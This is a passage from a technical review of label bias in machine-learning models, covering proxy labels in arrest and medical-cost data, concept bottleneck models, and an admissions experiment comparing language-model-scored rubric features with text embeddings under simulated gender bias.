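The formula's first three terms were chosen to resemble the pattern of rearrests in the data, and ρ was varied from −2 to 2. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests in a lightly policed district, the formula gives a 43 percent chance of offending. In a heavily policed district, the chance is 21 percent if ρ is −1 and 67 percent if ρ is 1.

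The smaller model was more reliable at ranking offenders above non-offenders when ρ was negative, and the larger model was more reliable when ρ was sufficiently positive. A developer cannot tell from the arrests which value of ρ is right, so the study shows what to do under each assumption about crime, but not whether real risk tools should leave out the neighborhood.

### Health needs and health costs

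The health data come closer to a real test because they include a measure of the true label. They are a synthetic copy of the records behind Obermeyer and colleagues' finding that a program predicting medical costs underestimated the needs of Black patients. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future costs. The kitchen-sink model used 150 predictors, covering current health, past costs, age, sex and race. The smaller model used only the 128 that described current health.

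The researchers then enrolled the patients with the highest predicted costs in a hypothetical care program and counted how many had at least three chronic diseases the following year. At every program size, the smaller model selected more of these high-need patients. It also selected more Black patients. Past costs predict future costs well, but they partly reflect how easily a patient can get care, and the larger model favored patients who would spend more over those who would be sicker.

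This result is good evidence that dropping features can improve both accuracy and fairness while the training labels stay the same. The researchers chose the 22 dropped predictors by their meaning, since none directly described the patient's health. But the evidence comes from one dataset, and a count of chronic diseases is itself only a proxy for medical need.

*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) uses the same synthetic data to study the effect of adding race alone. Without race, its cost model underestimated White patients' spending relative to Black patients' at the risk score that would prompt a referral, and Black patients had more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score. Adding race made average spending equal at that score, which looks fairer, but it widened the difference in chronic conditions. The paper measures differences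 between groups rather than overall accuracy, so its result supports the theorem only indirectly.

### Half of the rule is unobservable

To apply Corollary 1, a developer needs to know the sign of a feature's relationship to the proxy label, given the other features, and the sign of its relationship to the true label. The developer can estimate the first from the data, but not the second. If the developer had true labels for everyone, there would be no reason to train on the proxy.

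Using another proxy for the true label doesn't fully solve this. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) warns that such evaluations can depend heavily on the choice of proxy, and that it is unclear how well a model should have to predict that proxy. Mhasawade and colleagues could expose the bias in medical costs only by assuming that chronic conditions measured health equally well in both groups.

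Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting true labels for a small sample, such as a few hundred patients whom a hospital could examine thoroughly. A sample too small to train a model may still be large enough to compare models with different features. When true labels can't be obtained, developers can simulate them under a range of assumptions, as in the arrest study, or reason about how the proxy arose. The paper advises particular caution with features that have no direct bearing on the risk being predicted. Isley and colleagues credit this work with an important insight but object that it gives no constructive method for choosing which features to remove.

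### Letting experts choose the features

Isley and colleagues propose starting by deciding which features belong in the model. Experts usually can't say exactly how they weigh an applicant's strengths, but they can list the strengths they look for.

The theorem justifies using only these concepts if they screen off the remaining features, meaning that among applicants with the same concept scores, nothing else in the application is related to true quality. The covariance in the theorem is then zero, and any kitchen-sink model whose predictions differ from the concept model's is less accurate on the true label. The extra features don't change the unexplained variance and can only add absorbed error. With this one assumption, a developer no longer has to work out the sign for each of a thousand embedding dimensions.

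The information in the features matters, not their number. Including structured data and markers for missing values, the concept models in the admissions study had 811 features, not far below the roughly 1,000 in the black-box representation. When Isley and colleagues trained models on random subsets of 81 or more of these features, audit bias stayed near zero at every size, but the admitted class improved with the number of features.

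Their data allow a partial test of the screening assumption, because they treat the original admissions scores as the true labels. If the concepts contain everything relevant, gender should not help predict those scores once the model accounts for the concepts. Men scored 0.17 points higher than women with comparable concept scores, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.41. This result is consistent with the assumption but does not rule out a modest difference, and it tests only gender. More direct support comes from adding the black-box embedding to the concepts, which improved predictions of the biased scores and worsened predictions of the original ones. With only 1,112 applications, however, overfitting could explain some of that loss.

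The test's design also favored the assumption. Isley and colleagues built the concepts from the admissions officers' own scoring guide, and when an early model disagreed sharply with the officers, the researchers looked for relevant information they had missed. Concepts developed this way should account well for the officers' scores, but they may account less well for how good an applicant really is if the officers overlook something that matters.

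### When the concepts are incomplete

In practice, a list of concepts will probably leave out something relevant, and the embedding may contain it. Adding the embedding then reduces the unexplained variance as well as increasing the absorbed error. If the label error depends only on gender, as in Proposition 2, the increase is

(label gap)² × p(1 − p) × increase in R²,

where p is again the share of men and R² the share of the variance in gender that the features explain.

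Suppose half the school's applicants are women and the embedding raises R² from 0.05 to 0.95. Suppose also that true quality has a standard deviation of 2 points (a variance of 4) among applicants with the same concept scores. The table shows how much of that variance the embedding must explain before it improves accuracy.

| Label gap in points | Increase in absorbed error | Share of the remaining variance the embedding must explain |
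|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 0.23 | 5.6% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 22.5% |
| 5 | 5.63 | More than 100% |

The error from biased labels grows with the square of the label gap, so incomplete concepts matter most when the bias is small. With a half-point gap, adding an embedding that captures even a little of the information the concepts miss makes the model more accurate, but with a five-point gap, the largest in the admissions experiment, no embedding could make up for the bias it lets the model learn. A school that doesn't know how biased its evaluators are can't tell whether an embedding would help.

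Greater accuracy would not make the model that uses the whole embedding fairer. With a half-point label gap, the biased labels add 0.48 points to the difference between men's and women's average scores if R² is 0.95, but only 0.03 points if it is 0.05. If the school finds out which concept is missing, it can avoid choosing between accuracy and fairness by adding that one concept instead of the whole embedding.

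## Building concept features from documents and images

Before a classifier can use a list of concepts, a person or a program must read each application's documents and score every concept. Careless or biased scoring can undo the protection that a good list provides. The scoring methods come from research on concept bottleneck models, which were first developed for images, and from largely separate work on rubrics scored from text.

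### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard design. A concept predictor g turns an input x, such as an x-ray, into concept scores, and a label predictor f turns those scores into a prediction, f(g(x)).

A developer can make an ordinary neural network predict concepts by resizing one of its layers to hold one number per concept and adding a training penalty when those numbers differ from human-supplied concept labels. The training cases need both concept labels and final labels, but new cases need neither.

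Koh and colleagues tried this on 36,369 knee x-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing color. On the x-rays, the best bottleneck models predicted the severity of arthritis slightly better than an ordinary network, with a root mean squared error of 0.418 against 0.441. On the birds, the bottleneck models misclassified between 19.9 and 24.3 percent of the photographs, against 17.5 percent for an ordinary network. They wanted models that a doctor could question and correct, and did not study biased labels. A doctor could, for example, overwrite a mistaken score for bone spurs and see how the prediction changed.

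### Separate and joint training

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two stages:

- Independent training fits g to the human concept labels and, separately, fits f to those same human concept labels.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to the scores that g produces, so f can allow for g's mistakes.
- Joint training fits both stages at once, minimizing the label error plus λ times the concept error.

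Under joint training, the final labels influence g, so biased labels can bias the concept scores. Independent and sequential training avoid this because they fit g without using the final labels.

A simple case shows how much. Suppose the school trains jointly on a single concept, overall strength, measured on the same scale as the evaluators' scores, and that f passes this score on unchanged. A woman with a true strength of c has a recorded label of c − 1. If the network can tell from her documents that she is a woman, it will give her the concept score ĉ that minimizes

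(ĉ − (c − 1))² + λ(ĉ − c)²,

which is ĉ = c − 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, her score for "overall strength" is half a point too low. With λ = 0.01, it is 0.99 points too low, almost the evaluators' full deduction. Koh and colleagues used these two values for the x-rays and the birds, although they measured errors differently for the birds, so the arithmetic doesn't carry over exactly. With separate training, her concept score would stay at c.

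*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found signs that a jointly trained model learned information that helped it predict the target beyond what correct concepts would provide. Independent and sequential training did not reward the model for doing so. Concept scores from separate training can still leak information about gender, but the biased labels do not cause that leakage.

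This protection depends on where the concept labels come from. Koh and colleagues cleaned up the bird data by majority vote. If most photographs of crows showed black wings, they recorded black wings for every crow. That works for birds because their species labels are reliable. A school that filled in concept scores from what was typical of admitted and rejected applicants would copy its past decisions into the concepts before training began.

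With independent training, the label predictor tends to perform worse because it learns from human annotations but later receives noisier predicted scores (*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, 2025). Sequential training avoids this mismatch. Isley and colleagues built their admissions model in much the same way, with a language model first scoring the applications and ridge regression then learning from those scores.

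### Concepts named and scored by other models

Annotation is expensive. Labeling 11,788 bird photographs for 112 yes-or-no attributes takes about 1.3 million answers. Later designs avoid most of this work by using general-purpose models.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) summarizes one way to build concept features from images, the label-free concept bottleneck model. A language model proposes concepts, and a filter removes unsuitable ones. CLIP, a neural network trained to match images with captions, then scores how well each concept fits each image. A new layer on top of an existing image network learns to reproduce these scores, and a linear model that uses only some of the concepts predicts the final label. The learned scores are only as reliable as CLIP's, which may not reflect what a particular image shows.

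"Label-free" means that the method needs no concept labels. Its last step still learns from recorded outcomes, so biased outcomes can distort the weights on the concepts, but not the concept scores.

Isley and colleagues cite several systems in which a language model scores documents on named concepts. In some of them, the model also generates the concepts. These systems often predict about as well as black-box embeddings, and sometimes better when data are scarce. The research mainly aimed to make models interpretable, learn from small samples and cope with changes in the data. Isley and colleagues knew of no earlier work that used such features against label bias.

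Generating the concepts automatically saves labor, but someone still has to judge whether each concept is a legitimate reason to admit a person. A language model may generate any concept that tends to distinguish successful applicants, including ones that no school should reward.

### The admissions rubric

Isley and colleagues made that judgment together with the admissions staff of a master's program in public policy. They built the rubric in five steps:

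1. They started from the officers' own scoring guide, which divides the 4-to-20-point score into subcategories and describes what separates applicants at each point value.
2. For each type of document, they found where the guide mentions it and listed the information the guide relies on, such as the number of quantitative courses on a transcript.
3. They converted the applicants' PDFs to text and gave each document to GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, along with the criteria and a fixed format for the answers. The model returned a value for each criterion.
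4. They combined the values for each applicant, averaging over the five essays and over the three letters of recommendation. For transcripts, they kept undergraduate and graduate study separate and averaged within each level.
5. They revised the list over several rounds, using sharp disagreements between a preliminary model and the officers to find what it had missed. They also watched the officers at work and took part in committee discussions.

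The result was 396 features:

| Source | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 335 | Grades in microeconomics or calculus II; graduation honors |
| Letters of recommendation | 39 | Strength of the endorsement; mentions of relevant technical skills |
| Essays | 14 | Clarity of writing; whether the essay answers the prompt |
| Résumés | 8 | Years worked in each sector; seniority |

About 85 percent of the features come from transcripts. Most of these are facts a second reader could check, such as a grade in calculus. Rating the strength of an endorsement takes more judgment, and two careful readers might disagree.

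Averaging over three letters reduces the scorer's random errors by about 40 percent if the errors on different letters are unrelated. As with the evaluators' scores, averaging does not reduce a systematic error, such as taking half a point off every letter that says "she".

The fifth step could let biased judgments back in. Suppose the officers had marked women down, and the preliminary model disagreed with them about many female applicants. The researchers might then have searched those applications for what the officers might have noticed, and added a criterion that mainly served to explain the lower scores. GPT-5-mini would have scored this criterion without seeing an evaluator's score, but the bias would have influenced the choice of what to measure. The admissions experiment couldn't test for this, because Isley and colleagues added the bias to the scores artificially and built the rubric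 from the officers' actual practice.

Building the rubric also took a great deal of time and expertise. Isley and colleagues expect more capable models to automate some of the work, but warn that this may reduce discussion among the decision-makers about which factors should count.

### Random errors in concept scores

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the harm from wrong concept labels. They used the same bird photographs as Koh and colleagues. In the training data, they reversed each yes-or-no concept label with a fixed probability and, with the same probability, replaced the species label with another species chosen at random. When that probability was 40 percent, accuracy in identifying species fell from 74.3 to 4.0 percent.

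Park and colleagues don't say explicitly that the run behind this figure combined both kinds of error, but this makes little difference, because reversing only the concept labels did almost as much damage as corrupting both. Changing only the species labels did little damage, which they attribute to the simple linear model that predicts species from concepts and has little capacity to fit random mistakes. The experiment did not include errors that consistently disadvantage one group, so this finding may not apply to them.

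A 40 percent error rate is extreme, since at 50 percent the concept labels would contain no information. Smaller error rates also reduced performance, as the table shows. Concept accuracy is the same for independent and sequential training because both use the same concept predictor.

| Labels corrupted | Species accuracy, independent | Species accuracy, sequential | Concept accuracy, both | Species accuracy, joint | Concept accuracy, joint |
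|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 93.8% | 75.2% | 85.9% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 59.3% | 91.6% | 69.2% | 78.4% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 47.0% | 89.1% | 59.8% | 67.6% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 6.1% | 85.4% | 50.1% | 57.3% |

Joint training had the best species accuracy. At the highest error rate it still identified half the birds, but its concept scores were right only 57.3 percent of the time. The species labels had directly influenced the concept layer during training, and the network could use scores named for wing colors and beak shapes to pass on information about species. This helped here because random mistakes in the species labels did little harm. If the labels were biased, the same flexibility would let the bias into the concept scores.

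With separate training, species accuracy collapsed even though concept accuracy averaged 85.4 percent. The errors were concentrated in a minority of concepts, which were also the ones that most influenced the species predictions. Park and colleagues call a concept "susceptible" if its accuracy falls by more than the average for all 112 concepts, and about 23 percent of concepts met this definition. At the highest error rate, the model was right about susceptible concepts only 39.6 percent of the time, compared with 98.6 percent for the others. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the prediction were all susceptible.

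One likely reason is that when an attribute is rare, false reports of it can easily outnumber true ones. Suppose one applicant in twenty has taken a course in advanced mathematics, and a scorer gets 40 percent of the answers wrong. The scorer will report the course for 41 percent of applicants, correctly for 3 percent and wrongly for 38 percent. Yet a rare course may be what distinguishes an exceptional applicant, as a rare marking may distinguish a species.

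Park and colleagues also had ChatGPT annotate the birds, using the existing list of attributes. By their measure, its answers agreed with the human annotations only 21.8 percent of the time, yet a model trained on ChatGPT's answers identified 68.5 percent of the birds. The loss in accuracy was probably small because ChatGPT annotated each species as a whole. If it wrongly labels every bird of one species as having a red beak, that label still helps a model identify the species. A model's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that its concept scores measure the concepts they are named after.

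Random scoring errors can also create a disparity between groups even when the labels are accurate. Suppose that an applicant's quality equals the true strength of her endorsements, and that women's endorsements are on average one point stronger than men's. If the scoring errors vary as much as the true strengths do, the best linear model gives the measured strength half the weight it would without those errors. It predicts an average advantage of half a point for women, when the real advantage is a full point.

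### Two remedies for noisy annotations

Park and colleagues propose a two-part remedy. The first part is sharpness-aware minimization, a method for training the network toward parameters where small changes barely increase the error. At each step, it moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that increases the error most and calculates the update from there. This raised species accuracy under independent training from 50.3 to 54.2 percent when 20 percent of labels were corrupted, but only from 4.0 to 5.0 percent when 40 percent were corrupted.

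In the second part, a person corrects the concept scores the trained model is least certain about, those with predicted probabilities closest to one half. With 20 percent of labels corrupted, ten corrections per photograph raised accuracy to 85.1 percent, above the 74.3 percent for a model with clean labels and no corrections. With 40 percent corrupted, ten corrections raised accuracy to only 12.4 percent. Even correcting every concept in a normally trained model gave 53.1 percent, because the label predictor had also learned from the corrupted concepts. Ten corrections for each of the 1,112 applicants in the admissions data would require more than 11,000 human judgments, each of which could reintroduce a reviewer's bias.

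A second remedy, concept preference optimization, changes the objective used to train the model on concept labels. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts it from a method that trains language models on pairs of better and worse answers. The usual objective treats every concept label as correct, while the new one assumes only that the recorded label is better than a guess drawn from the model's own predictions. If the guess matches the label, the model learns nothing from that example.

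If the model gives the recorded label a probability of p, the usual objective changes the model in proportion to 1 − p, and the new one in proportion to (1 − p)². At p = 0.5, the new objective's change is half as large. Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels therefore distort each update no more than under the usual objective, and typically less. This guarantee is limited because the updates from correct labels shrink too.

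The experiments are more persuasive. In one, the researchers corrupted bird attribute labels at rates ranging from 10 percent where annotators had been most confident to 40 percent where they had been least confident. Species accuracy was 79.3 percent with the new objective and 73.3 percent with the usual one. With no added errors, the new objective still raised accuracy from 75.3 to 80.0 percent, perhaps because the routine cropping of training images can hide an attribute that is labeled as present.

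Penaloza and colleagues assume that the final labels are always correct, so their work addresses a different problem from label bias. They also train the two stages jointly, which means that biased final labels could influence the concept scores whichever objective they used for the concepts.

Neither remedy applies directly to the admissions rubric, because Isley and colleagues did not train GPT-5-mini on concept annotations. Repeated scoring and comparison with human scorers are more practical checks. Rubin and Grissom (2026) tested both checks in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, using aspiring Tennessee school principals' answers about how they would hire teachers. Six language models scored 188 written and 124 interview answers against detailed rubrics.

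About ten repetitions were enough for a stable average score. For the written answers, people had to score only 6 to 15 percent of the responses to estimate the agreement between model and human scores to within a tenth of its full-sample value. The strongest models often agreed with the average human score better than the human scorers agreed with one another. Agreement was higher for concrete criteria, such as which of two candidates a respondent preferred, than for the quality of the reasoning. This is encouraging for a rubric made up mostly of grades and courses, but less so for scores that rate the strength of an endorsement. The models' confidence ratings did little to help find doubtful scores, because about nine in ten fell between 0.6 and 1.

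### Testing the scorer for bias

GPT-5-mini read essays, letters and résumés that often revealed the applicant's gender, so it could have added its own gender bias to the rubric features.

Few studies have measured demographic bias in language models that score text against a rubric. The recruiter audits described earlier tested language models' hiring judgments, which are much broader than a single criterion. Rubin and Grissom come closer, checking whether the gaps between White and non-White respondents, and between men and women, were larger or smaller in the models' scores than in the human scores. The differences between the model and human gaps were generally small and not statistically significant.

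That result is only mildly reassuring. About 87 percent of the 200 participants were White, so the other group had roughly 26 people, too few to detect a modest bias. The comparison also uses human scores as its baseline, so it would not detect a bias against women if the human scorers and the models underrated them equally. Rubin and Grissom warn that the models may reproduce human biases at the same rate. Their texts were short answers and interview transcripts, so the findings may not hold for essays or résumés, and GPT-5-mini was not among the six models.

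Swapping gender cues requires no human baseline, because it compares the scorer with itself. Isley and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score male- and female-presenting versions of each application's essays, letters and résumé. Most features had nearly the same average score in both versions, but some shifted detectably. The researchers published the shifts without naming the features, so readers can't tell whether the shifts affected minor details or something as important as the strength of an endorsement. The text versions of the transcripts contained neither names nor explicit references to gender, so the researchers held the transcript features fixed and tested only the other 61 of the 396 features. About three of these would be expected to shift by two standard errors or more through chance alone.

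The effect of a shift depends on the feature's weight in the model, as the formula for audit bias in linear models showed. In the admissions experiment, the shifts produced almost no audit bias overall. But that result depends on the particular scorer, and Isley and colleagues used only one language model for the scoring. Another school that used a different language model or different criteria would have to run the test again.

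The swap also replaces "she" with "he" but keeps the recommender's adjectives and anecdotes. If recommenders praise women for being diligent and equally able men for being brilliant, GPT-5-mini may rate the men's endorsements as stronger in both versions, and the test will show no shift. Those ratings might even be accurate measures of each letter's strength. The bias would then be in the letters, and a more accurate scorer would reproduce it more closely.

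## The admissions experiment

Measuring how much label bias a model learns requires two sets of scores, one with the bias and one without. Real institutions have only one set, so Isley and colleagues created the other. They took the officers' scores for 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy and treated them as true. They then added a bias in favor of men to copies of the scores, trained models on those copies, and compared the applicants each model chose with those who would have been chosen using the original scores.

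### Design

The applications date from the 2025–2026 cycle. The added bias raises each man's score by an average of b points and lowers each woman's by an average of b points, with a standard deviation of 1 point. At b = 2.5, the highest value in the experiment, a man and a woman with the same original score end up five points apart on average, a very large bias on a scale from 4 to 20. At b = 0, neither gender has an advantage, but the recorded scores still contain random noise.

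The researchers mainly compared the rubric features with a black-box embedding. To make the embedding, they ran the transcripts, letters, essays and résumés separately through text-embedding-3-large, a general-purpose OpenAI model, and kept the first 250 numbers for each document type because they had few applications. They added some structured data, such as test scores, to both representations but left out gender and other demographic details, which a school probably could not lawfully use.

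They then fitted ridge regression models with nested cross-validation, so that no model was tested on applicants it had learned from. They divided the applicants into ten parts, trained a model on nine, and used it to predict the scores of the tenth, repeating this until they had predicted every part. Within each set of nine parts, they used a further ten-way split to choose the strength of the ridge penalty. They repeated the whole procedure 20 times.

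Finally, they ranked applicants by predicted score and admitted the top 20 percent, a plausible rate for a competitive program. They judged each admitted class by its share of women and its average original score.

### Swapping the gender cues

Résumés, essays and letters reveal gender in many ways besides the applicant's name. To measure audit bias, the researchers had GPT-5-mini copy each document word for word, mark every explicit cue to the applicant's gender, and supply male, female and neutral alternatives for each. The cues included pronouns, titles, family roles such as "daughter" and occupations such as "waitress". They also included membership in single-sex organizations, so a sorority was replaced with a plausible fraternity, and the rank of Eagle Scout with the Girl Scout Gold Award.

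A second model, GPT-5.4-mini, searched for cues the first had missed. A separate program checked that removing the markers restored the original text exactly. GPT-5-mini repaired any errors, and the cycle continued until fewer than 0.005 percent of the files had unresolved problems. People then reviewed the remaining problems. The researchers replaced each name with that of a random past applicant of the appropriate gender from the same country, since applications often reveal where a person comes from.

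The model had instructions to leave alone anything that merely correlates with gender, such as nursing, engineering or ballet, so the audit cannot detect a penalty for having been a nurse.

### Black-box embeddings

A ridge model trained on the embedding predicted gender almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.6 percent. With this much information about gender available, the admissions model's audit bias rose with b, broadly as the formula for absorbed bias predicts.

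The share of women in the admitted class fell steeply and was effectively zero at b = 2.5. The average original score of the class also fell because the model replaced higher-scoring women with lower-scoring men.

A simple calculation shows why the share of women among those admitted falls so quickly. Suppose half the applicants are women, the men and women are equally good, and the predictions of a model trained on true scores would have a standard deviation of 2 points within each gender. Suppose also that a model trained on the biased labels learns the full gap of 2b between men's and women's labels, and that the school admits the top fifth of applicants.

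| b | Women in the admitted class | Class average above applicant average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.8 points |
| 0.5 | 33% | 2.7 points |
| 1 | 18% | 2.5 points |
| 1.5 | 8% | 2.2 points |
| 2.5 | Under 1% | 2.0 points |

These results have the same pattern as the study's. At b = 0.5, a third of the women's places go to men, but the class average drops by less than a tenth of a point because most of the applicants whose outcomes change are close to the cutoff. A school that looked only at how well its students were doing could easily overlook a bias of this size.

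### Rubric features

Models trained on the rubric features had virtually no audit bias at any value of b. Across the whole range, they admitted the class that was most gender-balanced and had the highest original scores, even compared with three established methods for removing gender information from embeddings.

The absence of audit bias is the less informative of these findings, because the design made it almost certain. The test of the scorer showed that swapping the cues could change only 61 of the 396 features, and that these changes had little effect on the predictions.

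The makeup of the class is a harder test because it depends on all the information the features contain about real men and women. The rubric features predicted gender with an AUC of 61.7 percent (± 3.6 points), compared with 50 percent for guessing. They therefore contained some information about gender, which a model could use to learn part of the bias.

The earlier formula for the gap between real men and women gives a rough estimate of that part. In the simple bell-curve case, the rubric's AUC of 0.617 corresponds to an R² of about 0.04, and the embedding's AUC of 0.996 to about 0.91. With the largest label gap of five points, the biased labels would add about 0.2 points to the difference between men's and women's average predictions in the rubric model and about 4.6 points in the embedding model. Under the assumptions of the table above, a gap of 0.2 points would reduce women's share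 of the class from 50 to about 46 percent. The rubric blocks most of this bias but probably not all of it. The amount that gets through could be larger than estimated, because a better gender predictor might find information that ridge regression missed.

The claim about quality is also less certain on other measures. In an earlier draft, Isley and colleagues wrote that the rubric's advantage held for alternative measures of the class. In the current version, they say only that the rubric is competitive, but not always better, when they judge classes by previous grades and by scores on the GRE, a standardized test for graduate admissions.

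### Adding the embedding to the rubric

The kitchen-sink model received both the rubric features and the embedding. The broader set of features nearly eliminated the embedding model's preference for female-presenting applications at b = 0. But as b increased, the kitchen-sink model learned the added bias, much as the embedding model did. Good features can therefore correct bias caused by missing information, but they don't stop a model from using gender to predict biased scores when it can still infer gender from other inputs.

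Adding the embedding improved predictions of the biased scores and worsened predictions of the original ones. The embedding alone also did better than the rubric on the biased scores and worse on the original ones.

At b = 2.5, the recorded scores are on average 2.5 points too high for men and 2.5 points too low for women. A model with no information about gender cannot reproduce these shifts, so they add 2.5² = 6.25 to its mean squared error on the recorded scores. If half the applicants are women, the shifts cancel out in its predictions and add nothing to its error on the true scores. A model with full information about gender reproduces the shifts exactly, so the 6.25 is added to its error on the true scores instead. The charts in the earlier draft show similar magnitudes, with the kitchen-sink model's extra squared error on the true scores reaching about 6 and typical errors on those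 scores ranging from roughly 2 to 3 points.

Isley and colleagues also found that the measured difference in squared error matched the difference implied by the kitchen-sink theorem of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues. This partly answers the earlier concern about overfitting. Overfitting would make the kitchen-sink model worse even with unbiased labels, but it would not by itself explain why the difference grows with b.

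Similarly, the rubric already outperformed the embedding alone at b = 0, and that part of its lead has nothing to do with label bias. Most of the rubric features come from transcripts, and the researchers note that black-box embeddings capture past academic performance poorly. A language model can read "Calculus II, A−" and record 3.7, which ridge regression can use directly. An embedding that summarizes the entire transcript in 250 numbers may not hold that grade in a usable form. The evidence that the rubric resists label bias is that its lead widens as b increases, not the size of the lead at any one value.

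### Changing the models, the embedding and the group

The main results did not depend on ridge regression. The researchers repeated the analysis with LASSO, a similar method that gives many features a weight of exactly zero, and with random forests of 500 trees. With both methods, the models that included an embedding took on the added bias, and the models with only rubric features did not.

A second embedding model, the open-source mxbai-embed-large-v1, showed a similar but weaker effect. It predicted gender almost as well as OpenAI's, with an AUC of 98.2 percent, but its group signal was only 0.67, compared with 0.91 for OpenAI's. Each additional point of b should therefore add 1.34 points of audit bias rather than 1.82. The AUC reflects everything in an application that reveals gender, but the group signal reflects only the response to the swapped cues, so embeddings with nearly the same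 AUC can produce different amounts of audit bias.

To test whether the results were specific to gender, the researchers added a bias in favor of White applicants instead. They used only domestic applicants because race was missing for most international ones. The embedding predicted race with an AUC of 91.9 percent. As the bias increased, the class selected with rubric features changed much less in racial makeup than the classes selected with the embedding or the kitchen-sink model, and it had higher original scores. The researchers did not prepare White- and non-White-presenting versions of the applications, so they have no audit result for race.

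The experiment also tested random subsets of the rubric features. Even a tenth of the features kept audit bias near zero, but the admitted class was weaker, and its average GPA and GRE scores showed a similar pattern. An incomplete rubric therefore lowers the quality of the admitted class before it makes admissions unfair to women, at least when the label error depends only on gender. The result was much less favorable in a different test, where the bias rewarded certain college majors.

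### The rubric and the "true" scores share a source

The most serious objection is that the rubric and the original scores both come from the officers' scoring guide, so the rubric should predict those scores well whether or not they measure how good an applicant is.

The researchers also refined the rubric by studying cases where an early model disagreed with the officers. If some of those cases came from the same 1,112 applications, the test favored the rubric even more. Cross-validation would not correct for this, because the researchers would have chosen the features before dividing up the applicants.

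Related work shows how closely such features can follow the officers' judgments. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied nearly 7,500 applications to what appears to be the same program. They had a language model grade essays on seven criteria, such as clarity and commitment to public service, and weighted the grades to match the ratings of five admissions officers. The resulting scores correlated at 0.70 with the officers' ratings, accounting for about half of the variation.

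The objection weakens the claim that the rubric selects better applicants and the comparison of errors on the true scores, because both treat agreement with the officers as quality. Audit bias does not require the original scores to be right, because it compares a model's predictions for two versions of the same application. Nor does the finding that women disappear from the embedding model's class as b increases, but not from the rubric model's.

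The officers' scores may also contain biases of their own. In the essay study, officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected of being AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for the essay's measured quality, whether AI had written it, and basic facts about the applicant. The program prohibited AI writing, so a penalty could be legitimate, but the officers were often mistaken. A commercial detector classified only 67.8 percent of the essays they placed on the AI side of the scale as AI-generated, so some applicants probably lost points for essays they had written themselves.

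This error should have favored the embedding in the admissions experiment. An embedding of an essay can capture the style that made officers suspicious, while the rubric seems to have no feature for suspected AI use. However, it is uncertain how much of the penalty remained in the scores. The program overhauled its admissions process in the 2025 cycle after seeing the researchers' findings, and the 1,112 applications probably came from that cycle.

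### First-year grades as a second test

Isley and colleagues repeated the experiment with a true label that didn't depend on the officers' judgments. They used the grades that students who entered the program in 2024 earned in core quantitative courses in their first year. They then raised the men's grades and lowered the women's, varying b from 0 to 1 grade point. Each model selected the 20% of these students with the highest predicted grades.

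Rubric models selected students with higher actual grades than the embedding models did, and the gender balance of the selected group changed much less as the bias increased. Course instructors gave these grades without using the admissions guide, which partly answers the objection that the rubric succeeds only by agreeing with the people who helped design it.

Quantitative grades measure only part of what the program looks for. *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) describes what is apparently the same program's scoring system. Officers rate applicants on academics, leadership, service and receptiveness, and a weighted sum of the four ratings gives the score from 4 to 20. Grades in statistics and economics relate mainly to academics, and they are the outcome that a rubric consisting mostly of transcript features is best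 equipped to predict. The test provides no independent evidence that the rubric identifies future leaders or public servants, since the officers' scores are the only available standard for identifying them.

Even for grades, the features leave most of the variation unexplained. Gaebler and colleagues used 396 measures extracted from application documents, and information about applicants' previous universities, to predict grades in the first-semester statistics and economics courses. Across nine admissions cycles, the predictions accounted for 24 percent of the variation in grades, or 35 percent when the model also used GRE scores. A rubric with hundreds of reasonable criteria can still omit much that affects students' performance.

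The sample is also limited, because grades exist only for people whom the officers admitted and who chose to enroll. If the officers had wrongly rejected a certain kind of applicant, the data would contain no grades to reveal the mistake. The program enrolled 2,159 students over the nine cycles, or about 240 a year. If 2024 was typical, each model selected only about 48 people.

The grades also cover a narrow range. Most students receive a B+ or an A−, and almost nobody gets less than a B−. On the usual scale, a B− is worth 2.7 points and an A 4.0, a range of 1.3. At b = 1, the added bias separates men's and women's grades by 2 points on average, which is more than that range. The results for small values of b are therefore more relevant to real institutions than the results for large ones.

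Even a large improvement in prediction can have little effect on average grades. If predictions and outcomes follow bell curves, selecting the top fifth produces a class whose average exceeds that of all applicants by

1.4 × standard deviation of the outcome × correlation between prediction and outcome.

Gaebler and colleagues derive the difference between two selection policies from this relationship. In one comparison, adding GRE scores raised the explained share of the variation in grades from 18 to 35 percent. The correlation is the square root of that share, so it rose only from 0.43 to 0.59, and the average GPA of the selected class rose from 3.58 to 3.63. A difference in grades between the classes selected using the rubric and the embedding could likewise be consistent but too small for a school to care about. The stable gender balance is the more important result.

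### One program and one simple bias

The rubric is best suited to the kind of bias added here, which depends only on gender and leaves the relative value of courses, jobs and endorsements almost unchanged. The experiment shows that rubric features can keep a model from learning a general penalty for women, but it cannot show how much of the bias in real admissions scores is of this kind.

Simulation was still a sensible choice, because with real biased scores nobody would know the size of the bias or have the correct scores for comparison. Varying b also showed that the harm to women grows with the bias under one representation and hardly grows under the other, which is stronger evidence than a single comparison.

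All the admissions evidence comes from one program, whose staff had a detailed scoring guide and gave the researchers a lot of help. Isley and colleagues expect similar results wherever experts can state their criteria clearly, such as in hiring, but say this still needs testing. An employer with only a vague idea of what makes a good candidate would have less to put in a rubric, and the experiment with random subsets suggests it would therefore choose weaker candidates.

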